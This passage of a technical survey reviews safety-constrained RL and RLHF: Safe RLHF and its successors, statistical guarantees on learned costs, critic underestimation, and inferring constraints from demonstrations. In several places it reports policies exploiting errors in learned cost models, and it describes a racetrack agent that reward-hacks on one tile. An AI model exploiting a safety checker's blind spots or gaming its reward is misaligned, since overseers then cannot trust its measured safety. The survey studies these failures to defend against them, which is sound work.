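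Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new human judgements of the current model's responses and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that led to harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adaptive λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

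The fall in harm from 53% to 2% is based on human judgements, which makes it much better evidence than a fall in learned cost. However, the 14 categories shaped both the training labels and many of the evaluation prompts, and the method covers only single exchanges. Both the cost model and its evaluation could therefore miss harm that falls outside the categories or builds up over a conversation.

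The cost model also made errors on the harms it did cover. On test data it picked the more harmful of two responses about 75% of the time. The sign of its predicted cost matched the safe or unsafe label for 96% of responses in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Part of the problem is that the crowdworkers themselves disagreed. They agreed with one another on 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

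### False alarms and missed harm

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that pairwise training is the wrong way to learn a cost. If two responses are both harmless, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one, perhaps above zero. They add that k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels, and they give an example with only five responses.

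This count doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes both responses' labels for every pair, so five responses give 10 comparisons and 20 label terms, and the ratio is the same for any number of responses. The costs can also satisfy the comparisons and the labels together. For example, costs of −1, −2 and −3 rank three harmless responses and keep all of them below zero. A network might still give harmless responses costs above zero because of short training or inconsistent labels, but the loss doesn't require it.

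Their other objection is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to wording. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government information, apparently because it included words like "dangerous" and "unethical".

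Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. Many of the safe ones contained alarming words. They then generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF language model and with their own, CS-RLHF, and ran both cost models on all of them. Human experts checked the responses that each cost model marked safe:

| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Harmful according to experts |
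|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new cost model raised far fewer false alarms. Of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, it passed 714 that experts confirmed as safe, while the old cost model passed only 94 in total. The results were similar on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts containing both harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests. The new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two language models' responses, and the old one scored 0.07 and 0.32.

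But responses that the new cost model passed were about as likely to be harmful as those that the old one passed. Because the new model passed many more, it let through 72 harmful responses from Safe RLHF, compared with 8 for the old one. False alarms make an assistant less useful, but only missed harm can break a limit on true harm, because a cost estimate that is too high still satisfies the one-sided bound.

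Over 1,172 prompts, human judges found the language model trained with the new cost less harmful than the Safe RLHF model 677 times and more harmful 455 times, with 40 ties. Dropping comparisons may not explain the improvement, because the training data and the penalty method changed too. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. This may be because a safe or unsafe label treats mild and severe harm alike, while comparisons carry some information about severity.

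### Guarantees about the learned cost

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit on prompts outside the training set. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a probabilistic guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into two sets. It trains on one set, applying the limit to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then runs the trained model on the other set and calculates an upper confidence bound for the average cost. The method returns the model if this bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses.

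The guarantee covers sampling error, such as a test set that happens to contain unusually easy prompts. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model, because the average in the proof is an average of learned costs. If the cost model gives some kind of harmful response a cost of −3, testing on more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. The proof also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which may stop being true once people look for ways around the safeguards.

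HC-RLHF also drops the safe or unsafe labels from cost training and uses only comparisons. Shifting every cost by the same amount wouldn't change the training loss, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. A proof that the average cost is below zero is therefore hard to translate into a statement about harm.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. The trials measured success with the same learned cost, so they tested the statistical method, not the cost model. A small comparison with GPT-4 as judge was more independent of the cost model. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF model's response less harmful than the Safe RLHF model's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

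CS-RLHF applies a fixed penalty only when the average learned cost exceeds the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess below any chosen size, but this guarantee, too, is about the learned cost. In practice, they used a moderate penalty without calculating the size the theorem requires.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the average learned cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This would stop the new model from offsetting a few terrible responses with many very safe ones.

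The constraint they train with, RAD, is weaker. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a set amount. It ignores ranks where the new model's cost is higher, so a large improvement in ordinary responses could meet the requirement even if the worst responses got worse. Giving more weight to the high-cost end makes this less likely. They report that RAD reduced harm compared with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a benchmark outside the training distribution. But if the cost model scores a harmful response as safe, that response falls at the low-cost end and doesn't get the extra weight.

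A language model can also meet a cost limit without further training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several responses to each prompt and choose the one with the highest r − λc, after setting λ on a small number of prompts. Their proof bounds the error in λ from using so few prompts, but takes the reward and cost models as given.

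Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, come closer to covering errors in what the model learns about cost. They place the limit on c*, an unknown cost that they assume underlies people's comparisons, and analyse how far the trained model can exceed that limit. With a fixed dataset, the result depends on how well the data cover the possible prompts and responses. They remove this dependence by collecting new comparisons during training, with a bonus for exploring responses that the data don't cover. Even then, the limit applies to c* and not to h. If annotators consistently overlook some harm, c* will leave it out.

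### Safety feedback on whole trajectories

Robots and self-driving cars act over many steps, and judging each step would take people far too long. People can more easily watch a stretch of driving and mark it safe or unsafe, but the learning algorithm then has to infer which steps made it unsafe.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show a trajectory in segments to an evaluator, who can be a person or a program. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. Training on this product is unstable for long segments because the product gets close to zero. For example, a segment of a hundred steps that are each 95% likely to be safe has only a 0.6% probability of being safe.

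Giving every step the label of its segment avoids the product. An unsafe step always gets the right label, because its presence makes the whole segment unsafe, but a safe step gets the wrong label whenever its segment also contains an unsafe one. The estimated probability that a step is safe is the fraction of its appearances that were in safe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this probability is below one half and 0 otherwise.

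Suppose a robot often uses a harmless corridor that leads to a hazardous junction. The corridor appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, so its estimated probability of being safe is 0.4, and it wrongly gets a cost of 1. The junction never appears in a safe segment, so its estimated probability is 0 and its cost of 1 is correct. All the errors overstate the cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost of any policy is at least its true cost, so a policy whose learned cost is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit. Shorter segments reduce these errors but require more labels.

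The proof assumes correct labels for every state and a cost function that fits them as well as possible. In practice, a neural network estimates the costs of states that nobody has judged, and its estimates can be too high or too low. The method therefore collects feedback on a trajectory only when it contains enough new states. It groups similar states to decide which are new, so it may never collect feedback on a harmful state that looks much like a safe one the evaluator has already seen.

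In simulated robot and driving tasks, agents trained on this feedback performed about as well as agents given the true cost. The learned cost also worked for training a robot with a different body. *TraCeS* (2025) also addresses the problem of identifying which steps caused a violation when labels cover whole trajectories.

### Why choosing by estimated cost favours underestimates

Cost estimates can be right on average for every action and still be too low for the action the agent chooses. Suppose three actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 8.3. With a limit of 9, the chosen action looks safe on average, although every action exceeds the limit by 1. With ten actions, the average lowest estimate falls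 to about 6.9.

In general, if Q(a) is the true cost of action a and the errors average zero, then:

E[ min over a of (Q(a) + error) ] ≤ min over a of Q(a)

The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost. That estimate is right on average, so the lowest estimate tends to be too low. This bias is largest when many actions have similar true costs and the estimates are noisy. If one action costs 2 and the others cost 10, errors much smaller than the difference of 8 rarely change which action has the lowest estimate, so there is hardly any bias.

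This problem can also affect an agent that doesn't minimise cost but picks the most rewarding action that appears to be within the limit. Each action with a true cost of 10 has about a 31% chance of appearing to cost less than 9. With three such actions, the chance that at least one appears acceptable is about two-thirds.

In language models, the cost model's errors have the same effect. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. For a fixed λ, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). If the cost model understates a response's cost by e, that response's factor is exp(λe/β) times the factor for a correctly scored response with the same reward and true cost. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, understating the cost by 0.3 makes the factor about 20 times as large. So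 a cost model's estimates can be unbiased over the original model's responses but too low on average over the trained model's.

### Looking for over-optimised cost models

Researchers have measured this effect directly in reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. Training a language model on a proxy kept raising the proxy score, but after a point the gold score fell. A penalty for moving away from the original language model didn't measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues report that over-optimisation also persists in methods that train directly on preferences or that sample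 several responses and choose the best.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for a learned cost. Making one would require a gold cost model, a proxy trained on its judgements, and a record of both costs as optimisation continues. The results for rewards might not apply exactly, because a limit doesn't reward the agent for reducing cost indefinitely. Once the average cost is safely below the limit, λ falls and the agent has less incentive to find underestimated costs. Some incentive remains while the limit binds, because underestimated costs let the agent earn more reward without its estimated cost exceeding the limit.

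The table from Pandit and colleagues is a rough substitute, since it gives each cost model's results on the language model trained against it and on another one. If training exploited a cost model's errors, the share of harmful responses among those the cost model passed should be higher for the language model trained against it. The share was higher for the Safe RLHF cost model, at 8.5% against 5.7%, though these percentages come from only 8 and 13 harmful responses. It was lower for the CS-RLHF cost model, at 6.2% against 9.2%. The two language models also differ in how much harm they produce overall, so these figures neither show over-optimisation nor rule it out.

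Collecting new judgements as the policy changes should help, because people then label the responses that the latest training favours. Dai and colleagues did this in each of their three rounds. For reward models, Wang and colleagues describe evidence that retraining on new judgements slows over-optimisation, with a smaller gain from each successive round.

### Underestimating the long-run total

An agent that acts over many steps needs two things: a cost for each step, and an estimate of the total cost that will follow from a choice. A neural network called the cost critic usually provides the estimate. Either can be wrong, and the total error is the sum of the two:

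true total harm − estimated total cost = (true total harm − true total of c) + (true total of c − estimated total cost)

The first bracket is the error in the cost signal, whether a handwritten rule or a learned model produces that signal. The second is the critic's error, which can be large even if c matches harm exactly.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, study errors in the critic's cost estimates. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, training changes the policy to reduce the critic's estimate, which favours actions whose costs the critic underestimates. The critic's target for each step is the immediate cost plus γ times its own estimate for the next step, so errors spread backwards to earlier states and add up, as small errors in the cost itself do.

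To measure the bias, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. They tested CPO and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts λ according to the current violation, past violations and the recent change in cost. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments. Gao and colleagues plot the results as curves without giving exact figures, so the typical size of the bias is hard to state.

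Their correction, called MICE, keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the 10 most similar states in memory and calculates an extra cost:

extra cost = √( Σ ξ/(distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

A stored state identical to the current one adds 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. The critic then learns from the real cost plus β times a normalised version of this extra cost. Here β is an adjustable weight, not the penalty strength used for language models. It rises when the critic's estimates are lower than the observed totals and falls when they are higher. β also shrinks over time, so that the estimates can settle at the true values. The proof that they do so assumes a finite number of states and a separate table entry for each state and action, which isn't the case with neural networks.

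Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 10 million training steps and six runs per method. In the running tasks, where cost came from exceeding a speed limit, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and in the navigation tasks it substantially reduced violations. Its reward was usually similar to or better than that of the other methods, and its critic's bias moved close to zero. These results are also plotted as curves, so there is no exact percentage for the reduction in violations.

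Adding any extra cost might reduce violations simply by making the agent more cautious. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger margin wasn't reliably safer. They also trained two critics and used the higher estimate. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it, probably because the two critics tended to make the same mistakes. The benefit therefore seems to depend on adding the extra cost in the right places.

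MICE doesn't correct errors in the cost signal. In the experiments, the simulator supplied a noise-free cost, and the "true" totals were sums of that cost. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy and suggest storing states by their expected future cost, which would average out random errors but not systematic omissions. In Safety Gym, for example, hitting the vase incurs no cost, so MICE never stores a state because of it, and even a perfectly corrected critic would estimate its cost at zero.

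## Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

A handwritten rule or a safety label can only cover a harm that somebody noticed. Demonstrations can reveal a harm indirectly. Suppose an experienced driver steers the warehouse robot by remote control and always takes the long route C for a reward of 5, although route A would earn 10 and route B would earn 9. If the driver knows the routes and wants the reward, something must rule out A and B. An algorithm can infer this even if the robot has no sensor for broken parcels and the driver never explains what is wrong with the ramp.

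*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the lower, quicker one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge and would be eaten in the real world. The expert takes the upper bridge. An observer who knows that the lower bridge offers more reward can infer from the expert's choice that something makes it worth avoiding, even without knowing about the lion.

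### Inputs and output

ICRL starts from demonstrations, the trajectories of an expert who maximises a reward while respecting an unknown constraint. It also needs the reward and a way to predict the trajectories other behaviour would produce, such as a simulator or a model of the dynamics. It outputs either a set of forbidden state-action pairs or a cost function c with a limit b. An agent that maximises the reward under this constraint should behave like the expert.

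Knowing the reward is a strong assumption. Anwar and colleagues defend it by arguing that many tasks have the form "do this while not doing that", and that the "do this" part is often easy to write down. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest using either a generic reward, such as reaching the goal quickly, or one learned by IRL from demonstrations recorded before the constraint existed. An error in the reward can become an error in the constraint. If the driver also cares about battery use and the assumed reward omits it, a route the driver avoids to save battery will look forbidden. Even with the right reward, several constraints usually explain the same demonstrations.

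### How likely the demonstrations are

Real experts aren't perfectly consistent, so most ICRL methods assume that they choose better trajectories more often, not always. The usual model is the maximum-entropy model from IRL. For a trajectory τ with total reward r(τ) and a set C of forbidden state-action pairs, it gives:

P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids everything in C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant above 1 widens these ratios, which corresponds to a more reliable expert.

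If the demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N are independent, their joint probability is:

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(r(τ₁) + … + r(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

This formula holds only if C permits every demonstration; otherwise, the probability is zero. The rewards in the numerator don't depend on C, so the best constraint makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding a demonstration. It should rule out as much as possible of what an unconstrained expert would probably have done.

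Suppose there are three paths with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and all five demonstrations take the second. Without a constraint, the expert would take the first path with probability 0.665, the second with probability 0.245 and the third with probability 0.090. Forbidding paths changes the probability of the demonstrations as follows:

| Forbidden | Probability of one demonstration | Probability of all five |
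|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 0.0009 |
| Third path | 0.269 | 0.0014 |
| First path | 0.731 | 0.21 |
| First and third paths | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the first path makes the five demonstrations over 200 times as likely. Forbidding the third as well raises their probability from 0.21 to 1, but the evidence that the third is forbidden is weak, because an expert forbidden only the first path would still not take the third in any of five demonstrations about one time in five.

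Forbidding something that no demonstration contains can only reduce Z(C) and so raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The most likely constraint therefore forbids everything the expert didn't do, and an agent under it could only retrace the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry point out this problem and discuss three remedies: choosing from a library of plausible constraints, penalizing the size of the constraint, or adding small constraints one at a time and stopping early. They chose the third because a penalty on size requires comparing every combination of small constraints, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

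### The greedy algorithm

Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as a speed above 100 km/h. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. Predict how the expert would behave under the constraints chosen so far, and calculate the share of trajectories that would run into each candidate.
3. Ignore any candidate that a demonstration runs into. Of the rest, take the one with the largest share.
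4. Calculate how much this candidate would improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. If the improvement is no larger than a set threshold, stop. Otherwise add the candidate and go back to step 2.

The share in step 2 counts a trajectory once even if it enters a forbidden state several times, because one visit is enough to rule it out. Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. However, after i steps, the greedy choice is guaranteed to have eliminated at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i candidates would eliminate. This fraction is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two, and never less than about 63%.

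In step 4, the algorithm measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution equals the demonstrated one and grows as the two diverge. In the three-path example, where every demonstration takes the second path, the divergence is −log P(second path). It starts at 1.41, falls to 0.31 when the algorithm forbids the first path, and would fall to zero if the algorithm also forbade the third. The two improvements are 1.09 and 0.31.

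With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the algorithm would forbid the third path too. To stop after the first path, it would need a threshold between 0.31 and 1.09. The result also depends on how reliable the expert is. With a more reliable expert, modeled by rewards of 9, 6 and 3, the second improvement would be only 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 would leave the third path open. Such an expert would hardly ever take the third path even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is only weak evidence that it is forbidden.

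They chose KL divergence because it depends on the mix of demonstrated trajectories and not on their number, whereas the likelihood shrinks with every extra demonstration. Five demonstrations of the second path therefore lead to the same decision about the third path as five thousand, even though five thousand would be overwhelming evidence that the expert avoids the third. More demonstrations help when behaviour varies, because they give a better estimate of the mix. In a simulated 9 × 9 grid, false constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

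With 100 demonstrations in that grid, the algorithm found real constraints of all three kinds but missed some. For example, it didn't infer that moving diagonally up and left was forbidden, because an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move. Demonstrations only provide evidence about a prohibition if the expert would otherwise have had a reason to break it.

Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from earlier walks through the empty space, divided the floor into one-foot squares, and used their algorithm to infer which squares were forbidden. It found an obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, though forbidding the ones it found already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares as forbidden. A lower threshold might have found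 more of the obstacle but produced more false alarms.

Two limits of the method matter outside the laboratory. First, every demonstration must respect the constraint. If one volunteer in a thousand had stepped on a square of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have forbidden that square. Second, the formula for P(τ | C) is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. The factor exp(r) makes the winning trajectory about 22,000 times as likely as the losing one, as if the expert could choose to win. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a fix called maximum causal entropy, which models the choice of each action given the current state and leaves the outcome to chance.

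### Learning a feasibility function with a neural network

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network, the feasibility function φ(s, a), whose output lies between 0 for forbidden and 1 for permitted. The feasibility φ(τ) of a trajectory is the product of φ over its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to forbid the whole trajectory. Putting φ(τ) in place of the yes-or-no condition gives the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

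L = average over demonstrations of [ r(τ) + log φ(τ) ] − log ∫ exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) dτ

Training changes the network's weights to increase L. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, is:

∇L = average of ∇log φ(τ) over demonstrations − average of ∇log φ(τ) over the agent's trajectories

The second average comes from differentiating the logarithm of the integral. It weights each trajectory by exp(r(τ))φ(τ) divided by the integral, which is the trajectory's probability for an agent that maximises reward under the current constraint. So training raises feasibility where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes. When both visit the same places equally often, the two averages cancel and learning stops.

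In the three-path example, suppose φ starts close to 1 everywhere. The expert always takes the second path and the agent takes it with probability 0.245, so the gradient pushes log φ up on that path with a strength of 0.755. It pushes log φ down with a strength of 0.665 on the first path and 0.090 on the third. As the first path becomes infeasible, the agent takes the third more often, and the downward push on the third grows towards 0.269. Without some correction, the network would eventually forbid both the first and third paths.

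Anwar and colleagues add a penalty of δ(1 − φ(τ)) for each demonstrated or sampled trajectory, with δ below 1, to favour the smallest constraint that explains the data. In this example the penalty slows the loss of the third path but doesn't prevent it. If the agent takes that path with probability p, the likelihood pushes φ down there with strength p/φ, and a penalty averaged over the same trajectories pushes it up with strength pδ. The upward push is always smaller because φ and δ are both below 1. Ending training early might keep the path from being lost.

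Estimating the gradient requires trajectories from an agent that obeys the current constraint, so the policy must be trained further after each change to φ. The agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus, which keeps it close to the maximum-entropy model, while keeping the expected value of 1 − φ(τ) below a small limit. The limit can't be zero, because the network's output never reaches 1 and no policy could satisfy it. An adaptive multiplier λ enforces the limit, as in other Lagrangian methods.

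Training a policy is slow, so the method updates φ several times before training a new policy. The sampled trajectories then come from a policy trained under an older version of φ. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each step's contribution by φ_new(s, a)/φ_old(s, a). If an update has cut the feasibility of a step from 0.8 to 0.4, that step counts half as much, since an agent under the new constraint would take it less often. These weights become unreliable when the two versions differ a lot, so the method estimates how far apart the policies under the two versions are and trains a new policy once the distance passes a threshold. Later methods, including the one in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still alternate between training a policy and updating the constraint.

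Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on a case of reward hacking. An agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points each time it moves onto a marked tile, and the designers want it to drive laps. The agent instead steps back and forth on one tile unless it is constrained. When trained with a constraint inferred from an expert who drives laps, it matched the expert. The method also reached expert-level reward on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which had to stay out of a region behind them even though walking backwards into it would have earned more.

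A variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) did the same. It trains a network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's and penalises the agent for behaviour that looks unlike the expert's. The methods differed when the Ant's constraint was reused on two other robots. Only the constraint learned by the paper's own method allowed expert-level reward. Agents under the GAIL constraint never violated the true constraint, but they earned less than an agent trained with no constraint, apparently because the learned constraint forbade too much.

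### Soft constraints

Methods that learn hard constraints assume that the expert never breaks them. But if wind can push a drone into a no-fly zone, even the best pilot will sometimes end up there. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) instead infers a cost whose expected total stays within a limit, as in a standard CMDP.

They fix the limit b in advance, because multiplying both the cost and the limit by the same number changes nothing. Their method then repeats two steps:

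- **Policy step.** Find the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is at most b, and add it to a list.
- **Cost step.** Choose the cost function that makes the cheapest policy on the list as expensive as possible, while the expert's expected cost stays at most b.

Each round finds a policy that outperforms the expert under the current cost function, then tries to adjust the cost function so that this policy violates the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the last policy found behaves exactly like the expert if rewards are non-negative, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy earns the same expected reward as the expert.

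The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's total is exactly b. The expert's policy is always within the limit, so the policy step never finds a policy that earns less. Until it finds the expert's policy, it finds only policies that earn more. Those policies would all exceed the limit under this cost, so the cost step can always rule them out. The argument is valid, but we can infer little about harm from the guarantee, because a cost that only forbids earning more than the expert can be enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

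The uniqueness condition is also hard to meet. In the three-path example, an agent that chooses the first or third path with equal probability earns 2 on average, the same as the expert earns on the second. Such mixtures are common when agents can randomise.

The practical version of the method loses the guarantee. Its cost step raises the average cost of all the policies on the list instead of the lowest cost, which is easier to compute. It gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's, because otherwise training would try to raise and lower the cost of the same states at once. In two grid worlds, raising the fixed limit b from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 increased the number of state-action pairs with high costs and made the learned cost less accurate. A looser limit allows more cost to be assigned to states that the expert visits.

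Gaurav and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints in six simulated environments. Their method had a lower error than Anwar and colleagues' method in all six, ranging from 0.08 against 0.11 in one grid world to 0.07 against 0.41 on the Ant. Gaurav and colleagues note that the older method may have needed more careful tuning. On HalfCheetah, the older method matched the expert's behaviour somewhat better on average, although its constraint error was seven times as large (0.35 against 0.05). Results varied a lot between runs, but a method can apparently imitate the expert well while learning a badly wrong constraint.

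They also tested slippery versions of one grid world, where a move sometimes went in a random direction. The constraint error was 0.08 with no slipping, 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 again at 50%. A little randomness exposes the agent to more states, which helps the method decide which ones to avoid, but too much makes the demonstrations noisy.

On data from German motorways, Gaurav and colleagues' method inferred that a car travelling at 20 metres per second should keep 60–80 metres from the car ahead, measured between the cars' centres. At about 40 metres per second, the gap was 125–150 metres. Both gaps are roughly 3–4 seconds of driving. They look sensible, but nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so the error can't be calculated. The researchers also expect that if the drivers were driving badly, the method would produce a constraint that makes bad driving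 optimal.

### A common benchmark

Early ICRL papers each tested their methods in their own environments. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a shared set of tests. The results give a fair picture of the field in 2023. Five tasks use simulated robots that earn more reward by entering a forbidden region. Two more use 3,041 scenes from the German motorway data, one with a speed limit of 40 metres per second and the other with a minimum gap of 20 metres. To produce the demonstrations, the researchers trained an expert agent with access to the true constraint and normally kept only the runs that respected it.

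Each method then had to infer the constraint and train a new agent under it. The benchmark records the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break the true constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before any violation. It compares four methods. GACL is a version of GAIL, BC2L trains a classifier to separate expert trajectories from the agent's, and MECL is the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a probability distribution over the feasibility of each state-action pair instead of a single value. The violation rates were:

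| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, gap | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was reliable. On the pendulum and swimmer, even the best method broke the constraint in about two runs out of five. GACL had the lowest or joint lowest violation rate on six of the seven tasks, but often because its agents did little that was useful. Its feasible reward on the Walker was 28, compared with 127 for MECL and 93 for VICRL, and its cars frequently drove off the road. VICRL had the highest feasible reward on four of the seven tasks. It requires the agent to respect many sampled constraints instead of one best guess, which probably made the agent more careful.

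Liu and colleagues also directly compared learned and true constraints in four small grid worlds. Most of the methods produced agents that behaved much like the expert, but the learned constraints differed greatly from the true ones and were usually larger. The penalties on constraint size in MECL and VICRL had a limited effect, which is consistent with the calculation for the three-path example.

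Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on demonstrations that sometimes broke the constraint. The new agents then violated it more often and earned less reward. MECL was the most robust, but it still got much worse when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. In another test, they added random noise to the robots' movements, which made little difference until the noise became large. Small amounts even reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, because the methods learned stricter constraints.

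The true constraints in the motorway tests were also weaker than ordinary safety advice. At the average speed of about 30 metres per second, a gap of 20 metres leaves less than a second to react, whereas the usual two-second rule requires 60 metres. An ICRL method could therefore score perfectly on this test and still produce a car that follows too closely. When Liu and colleagues tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, even an agent that knew the constraint drove poorly, often leaving the road to keep its distance.

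### Comparisons since 2025

Researchers have since proposed several alternatives, but mostly tested them on different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), the SCOPIL method averaged 0.045 and 0.042 violations per game on two simple constraints. ICRL averaged 0.52 and 1.02, apparently because its agents settled into only some of the behaviours the expert showed. However, the second constraint was not a demanding test, since SAC, a standard RL algorithm, also satisfied it.

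*ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order of events, such as "fetch the key before opening the door." A feasibility function of a single state and action can't represent this rule unless the state records whether the agent has the key. The experiments compare ILCL with ICRL in the training environments and in 18 new ones.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also criticize the likelihood itself. They argue that judging a whole trajectory at once can be both too strict and too lenient. One unfamiliar step can bring the product φ(τ) close to zero and make an otherwise safe trajectory look very unlikely, so the agent never learns how to get back to safety. But a feasibility of 0.5 only halves a trajectory's weight, while 3 extra units of reward multiply it by about 20, so a high-reward trajectory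 of doubtful safety can look very likely. Their method, SafeQIL, scores individual steps. It estimates the long-run value of each action and holds that value down in states unlike those in the demonstrations, while still favouring actions that lead back to familiar states. It aims to learn a safe policy without recovering the constraint.

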